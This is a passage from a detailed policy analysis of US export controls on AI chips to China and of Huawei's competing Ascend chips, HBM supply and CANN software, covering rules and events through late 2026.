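In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory package, so a stack that covers 100 square millimetres is restricted if it carries more than 200 gigabytes per second. Each stack on the P100 of 2016 carried 183 gigabytes per second, and each stack on the H100 carries 670. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, exporters can generally still sell memory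 built to the old HBM2 standard, but not to its successors.

This limit applies only to memory sold on its own. Memory packaged with a processor is exempt because the processor limits cover the whole chip. The rule therefore did not affect the H20, but it was a problem for Chinese companies that make their own accelerators and need to buy memory for them.

The outgoing Biden administration published a much broader rule in January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies, and it added the first controls on the weights of certain closed models. It exempted small buyers outside the restricted countries. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit for this exemption as a total TPP of 26,900,000 per customer per year,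 about 1,700 H100s or 480 B300s.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. This caused confusion because the rule had moved some older requirements to new places in the regulations, including the licence requirement for Chinese companies' sites abroad. The bureau later had to issue guidance confirming that this requirement still applied, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports.

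### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the published limits. The government reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. To allow the sales, the bureau changed how it handles applications for chips above the limit and left the limit itself unchanged.

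The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaces the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These numbers fit closely around AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

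- Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take manufacturing capacity away from chips for the American market.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

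The more lenient policy covers only users inside China and Macau. Applications to supply a Chinese company's data centre abroad still face a presumption of denial, so under the rules as written, such a company can get H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore.

The cap still allows large sales. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them to American customers. The cap is half of those American sales, or 850,000 chips. Including AMD's chips brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, almost seven times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The cap is unlikely to grow much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. Chinese customers had reportedly ordered far more than it allows, over two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

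The same think tank worries about the chips that Nvidia would otherwise have made. An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight of the same kind. If memory is the bottleneck and suppliers can't make more, 100,000 H200s for China use up the memory for 75,000 B200s. The B200's TPP is 36,000, so for each H200 exported, Nvidia gives up:

$$\frac{0.75\times36{,}000}{15{,}800}\approx1.7\ \text{times the H200's TPP}$$

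This is the worst case, since memory makers do expand when demand is high. The condition about delays should also protect American customers if exporters certify it honestly, but it doesn't protect customers in Europe or Japan.

Nvidia has also worked on a stronger chip for China, the B30A, which is roughly half a B300. Half a B300 has a TPP of up to 30,000, about six times the 4,800 limit. The Institute for Progress says the B30A would exceed the export limits more than 18 times over, which is true only of the 1,600 limit for dense chips. More importantly, a training cluster of B30As would cost an estimated 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

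### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent one located in another country and send its data there. The bureau had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

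The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of AI throughout because an executive order requires it.)

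A "large amount" means a total TPP above 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers, so its owner may need a licence for chips it has had for years. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they risk restrictions on future purchases.

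The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, because it considers them harmless to national security. The exemption will be hard to check because the same GPUs can run a recommender or train a language model. To check it, data centre operators have to know what their customers are running as well as how many chips they use.

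The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to American companies' data centres in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, and it removes most of the diffusion rule from the regulations.

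### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The number of chips that reaches the new limit depends heavily on their generation:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | about 5,060 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

One rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has a total TPP of about 10 million, based on a dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP/s per GPU. A data centre that rents two full racks to a Chinese company therefore exceeds the limit.

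This is small by frontier standards, but not trivial. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would do about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. They would need a little over seven months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5, a model that scored close to GPT-5.

This limit will become outdated in the same two ways as the legal thresholds for training compute. As chips get cheaper, more customers will exceed it, and as algorithms improve, developers will be able to do more while staying below it. At the prices used earlier, 760 H100s cost about $20 million, while the same TPP in Blackwell Ultra chips costs about $8.5 million. The bureau would have to raise the limit to keep the rule aimed at large customers, but lower it to keep a given level of AI ability out of reach.

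The limits for single chips have a simpler problem, which is that they stay fixed while chips improve. In 2020 only the best chip, the A100, had a TPP above 4,800. The B300's TPP is nearly 12 times that figure, and Rubin's is 29 times. If the limit stays at 4,800, the chips China can buy without a licence will fall further behind the best ones every year, even without a decision by the US government to widen the gap.

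### The Megaspeed inquiry

The November rule followed a political dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, partly to Chinese customers. Renting to them was not in itself illegal at the time, but some advanced Nvidia chips are suspected to have ended up in China, and exporting them there would have required a licence.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the government's account of the case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal part of the case. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible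 false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. The US government has promised action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so the central allegation remains unproven.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly on the case, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule.

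Other evidence of diversion is also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes Chinese investment documents and tenders that Bloomberg reviewed. They include plans for about 80,500 H100s and H200s in a single data centre in Xinjiang, which would amount to about 106 times the new limit on remote computing. The documents show that the planners expected to get restricted chips, or wanted investors to think so, but not that the chips ever arrived.

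### How large is the gap?

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the effect of the rules by comparing the best chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could export to China. For 2025 these were the B300 and the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Allowing exports of the H200 reduced the ratio to 3.54. The ratio would have been the same under the original 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, because the H800 and H200 have the same TPP.

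The ratio depends on what one measures. The first and last rows are from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and the others follow from the chips' specifications:

| B300 compared with | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 15 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |

The H200 was much better than the H20 for training. For generating text for a few users at a time, which depends on memory bandwidth, the H20 was never behind by more than about a factor of two. The per-dollar figures are probably the most relevant for a large company, since it can make up for weaker chips by buying more, if it can get enough of them and has the electricity to run them.

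These estimates are already out of date. With Rubin as the best American chip, the ratio by TPP is nearly 9 for the H200 and 59 for the H20. They also assume that nobody smuggles chips or rents them abroad, and that no company outside American control sells anything comparable. (Huawei does make competing chips, though in much smaller numbers than Nvidia.)

### Does a temporary gap matter?

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They cite Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution. The technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe, and Britain lifted the ban in the mid-nineteenth century. They argue that controls also give the target country a strong reason to develop alternatives, and that investing in research is a better way to stay ahead.

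The comparison with textiles is only partly convincing. Samuel Slater, an English mill worker, emigrated in 1789 and built spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Nobody could do that with a modern chip, because making one takes lithography machines that only ASML sells and that the United States and its allies also restrict. But the point about incentives holds. When companies warned that the 2022 rule was already helping Chinese suppliers, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that this might happen, but replied that it had aimed the controls at items China needed and could not yet make.

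Supporters' case for the controls doesn't depend on the gap being permanent. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. At that rate, a rival two years behind has about a sixteenth as much. If the most important uses of AI, military or otherwise, arrive within the next few years, a two-year delay could determine who has them first. The bureau evidently thinks even months matter. It refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile.

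The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that H200 sales at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026, and by even more for inference. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have had as much computing power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had in March. The percentage is uncertain because nobody outside China knows how much computing power the country has, but even if the true increase were half as large, the sales would more than double China's computing power. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes China's existing stock as a mixture of Huawei chips, H20s bought before the ban and smuggled Nvidia chips.

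The record since 2022 is weak evidence for or against either view, because the controls have rarely been tight for long. For the first year, Chinese companies could buy H800s that matched the H100's arithmetic speed, and until November 2026 they could rent the best chips abroad. A US government decision, rather than smuggling or Chinese engineering, produced the largest reduction in the gap so far, from 23.6 to 3.54.

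## China's own chips and software

A Chinese company that can't get Nvidia's chips can buy domestic ones. The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI cards delivered in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million and Chinese companies 1.65 million. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but its chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and many contain foreign parts.

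### Ascend and Siyuan

Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, puts two similar dies in one package. Its 16-bit peak is roughly 800 trillion FLOP/s, about four-fifths of the H200's, but its real performance is lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100.

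The 910C also isn't purely Chinese. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US export controls.

Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for this year's chip, the Ascend 950. The 950 adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, but its 16-bit peak is only 486 trillion FLOP/s. It comes in two versions with the same dies. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and is meant for processing prompts. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating text and training.

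| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Manufacturing process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,800 | 128 | 3.2 | 7 nm class, TSMC or SMIC |
| Ascend 950PR | 7,800 | 128 | 1.6 | SMIC N+3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 7,800 | 144 | 4.0 | SMIC N+3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | TSMC, 4 nm class |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 288 | 8.0 | TSMC, 4 nm class |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | TSMC, 3 nm class |

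The Atlas 350, the card that customers can buy, is slower still. Huawei announced a 4-bit peak of 2 petaFLOP/s for the 950PR chip. Its white paper, as summarised in *Ascend 910*, lists 1.78 petaFLOP/s for the full chip and 1.56 for the version in the Atlas 350, which has 28 of the 32 matrix cores. TrendForce cites a claim that the 950PR has nearly three times the computing power of Nvidia's H20. That is about right at 16 bits. But the H20 has nearly three times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth, so it should be much faster at generating text for a single user.

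An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the gap between the two countries' best chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold between the 910C and Nvidia's B200. By TPP, Rubin is now 18 times as powerful as the 950. Part of this gap comes from Rubin's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, but the 950 would have fallen behind anyway because it is slower than the 910C at 16 bits.

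The next chip, the Ascend 960, should have twice the 950's speed and slightly more TPP than the H200. Huawei had planned it for the end of 2027, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version will arrive three quarters early. If the 960 meets its specifications, Rubin's lead will fall to about ninefold until Nvidia's next chip appears.

Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes the Siyuan line of chips. The Siyuan 370, from 2021, peaks at 256 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's peak. Cambricon has not published full specifications for the later Siyuan 590, which analysts usually compare with Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

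### More chips, more power

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks, and any chip can reach any other at full speed, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, 3.9 times as much as a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and has 1.7 times the peak 16-bit speed. Each operation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy.

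The newer chips don't seem to have closed this gap. The Atlas 350 is rated at 600 watts and the B300 at 1,100:

$$\frac{2{,}250/1{,}100}{425/600}\approx 2.9$$

At 16 bits, the B300 therefore does 2.9 times as many operations per watt.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend chips. Converge Digest gives its peak 8-bit performance as 8 exaFLOP/s (8,000 petaFLOP/s). About 460 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs could match that. If each Ascend chip draws 600 watts, the chips alone need 4.9 megawatts. The Rubin GPUs would need about 1.5 megawatts, based on the 3.2 kilowatts per GPU that Nvidia reported for its inference test, which includes the rest of the system.

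The SuperPoD does have far more memory than those Rubin GPUs, about 1,180 terabytes compared with 130, which helps it serve large mixture-of-experts models. But Huawei could not give all 8,192 chips full-speed links to one another. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD, and messages between distant chips share links that may be congested. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well this works.

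Huawei also plans "superclusters" of several hundred thousand chips. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports Huawei's claim that one of these would be 2.5 times the size of xAI's Colossus and have 1.3 times its computing power. By those figures, each Huawei chip would contribute about half as much computing power as one of xAI's.

China can probably supply the extra power, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. The number of chips is a harder limit, because a supercluster of 500,000 would use a third of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

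### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC depends on, so it uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its roughly twofold lead until 2030.

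Large dies are especially hard to make on such a process. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone chips, with an area of 137 square millimetres, come out working. If flaws are equally common everywhere, the yield for a die of area *A* is:

$$0.7^{A/137}$$

The 910C has dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would have a yield of 18%. The 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres, and 35% would work. Switching to the smaller die would thus double the amount of usable silicon per wafer, which is the likely reason Huawei accepted a slower chip. (The real yields are unknown, and Huawei can sell dies with a few faulty cores.)

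High-bandwidth memory is the tightest bottleneck at present. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei is coping:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips made in 2026 |
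|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are speculative. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors suspected of supplying China.

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It started with phone chips in 2026 and won't stack an Ascend chip this way until 2030. A stack works only if both dies do. By the formula above, about half the stacks of two phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

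### How much computing power Huawei produces

In a high scenario that deliberately doubles Huawei's output, McGuire estimated that Huawei produced about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and forecast 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. People often quote these figures as a central estimate, but the median scenario starts below 3% and falls to 1%.

| | Huawei's chips, 2025 | Huawei's chips, 2026 | Computing power relative to Nvidia's, 2026 |
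|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | under 3% |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2,000,000 | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 | 3.8% |

Newer counts are closer to the high scenario. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, the number McGuire had considered very aggressive. Voronoi's shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 also imply a share of 4.5%. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia.

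The forecast of a decline still looks plausible. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. That slightly understates what China can make by itself, because it leaves out the 950PR. Adding those 750,000 chips to the 240,000 with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents this year, or 2% of Nvidia's total. The early arrival of the 960 won't help much while HBM is scarce. It is twice as fast as the 950DT but has twice the memory, so a given amount of HBM supports the same computing power.

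Huawei does somewhat better when output is measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's by that measure in 2028.

### CANN

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It contains the compiler, the runtime, libraries of ready-made kernels and the software that moves data between chips. Huawei first released it in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

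Ascend's hardware is part of the reason CUDA code has been difficult to port. An Ascend chip has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, and on older models each instruction worked on a whole block of numbers. CUDA code, which describes what a single thread does, didn't fit this design. The Ascend 950 adds support for CUDA-style threads, which should make porting easier.

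Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source, and a month later promised to finish by the end of the year. For the compiler, it promised to open only the interfaces, not the source code. Huawei also decided to open-source its Mind series of development tools and its openPangu models, according to *Huawei announces new Ascend chips, to power world's most powerful clusters* (The Digital Insider, 2025). Epoch AI reports that many of CANN's components are now public. Like AMD's ROCm, CANN is largely open to read but supports only one company's chips.

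PyTorch runs on Ascend chips through a plug-in called torch_npu, which uses the same PyTorch extension point for new hardware as Google's TorchTPU. A developer writes `.to("npu")`, and the plug-in passes each operation to CANN's kernels. Developers can write custom kernels in Ascend versions of Triton and of TileLang, an open-source tile language from researchers at Peking University. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published kernels in TileLang as well as CUDA, and Huawei and Cambricon supported the model the same day.

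Huawei's Ascend ecosystem still has few developers. Huawei's chairman David Wang said in September that it had 5,270 active developers a month, AsiaOne reports. Nvidia counts millions of developers, though probably by a looser definition.

### Trained on Nvidia, served on Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use more domestic ones to run finished models.

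Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training. A fault during inference may spoil a few replies, while a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Nvidia and Huawei both supported DeepSeek's V4 model when it came out, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

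Training on Ascend is possible, though. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It reported using 30% of the chips' peak speed, close to DeepSeek-V3's 33% on Nvidia chips. The Chinese developer Zhipu says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend. The Pangu result shows what Huawei's own engineers can achieve with their chips, but the failure of R2 suggests that outside customers have had a much harder time.

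### Beijing's own limits

When the United States agreed to sell H200s to China in December 2025, Beijing was already steering companies towards domestic chips, and it did not let them buy H200s until July 2026. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance had to apply, stating how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000, less than a quarter of the US cap. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

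Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $26,000 per chip, that is roughly 92,000 H200s, or a tenth of the computing power Huawei is expected to produce this year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt has raised doubts about the licensing deal's future.

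Beijing kept restricting purchases after Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. This is evidence against McGuire's earlier claim that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips.

### Do the controls create a rival?

As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that selling to China keeps Chinese customers dependent on American technology. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls, as quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Futurum's *Escape Velocity* estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion two years later. Bernstein Research, cited by Forkast, expects China's production capacity to exceed its demand by 2028.

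McGuire concludes from Huawei's case that the controls are working, because the company's chips are falling further behind and it can't make enough of them. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that its biggest constraint is a lack of computing power. Some American lawmakers also object to sales on military grounds. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a purchase in October by a university with close ties to the Chinese army.

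Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Huawei could win the entire Chinese market and still produce only a few percent of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei's revenue shows it has customers, but it recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a component shortage. Bernstein's forecast of a surplus by 2028 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast unless Chinese demand is very low.

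The two sides are also partly discussing different controls. The ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, while the restrictions on lithography machines and HBM keep Huawei from supplying those customers. So far the limit on supply has had a much stronger effect. A government could in principle keep the equipment controls while allowing more chip sales.

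Selling more chips to China probably would not stop it from building its own. Huawei released CANN in 2018 and the first Ascend 910 in 2019, years before the 2022 controls, and Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed the sales. The controls probably sped up a project that China would have pursued anyway.

Huang's argument is strongest for software, which Huawei can improve without better lithography machines. Nvidia improved CUDA by working with demanding customers who kept finding its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers, who are short of computing power and often publish their work, could help Huawei improve CANN in the same way. As long as they train their best models on Nvidia chips whenever they can get them, CANN gets less of this testing where it most needs it.
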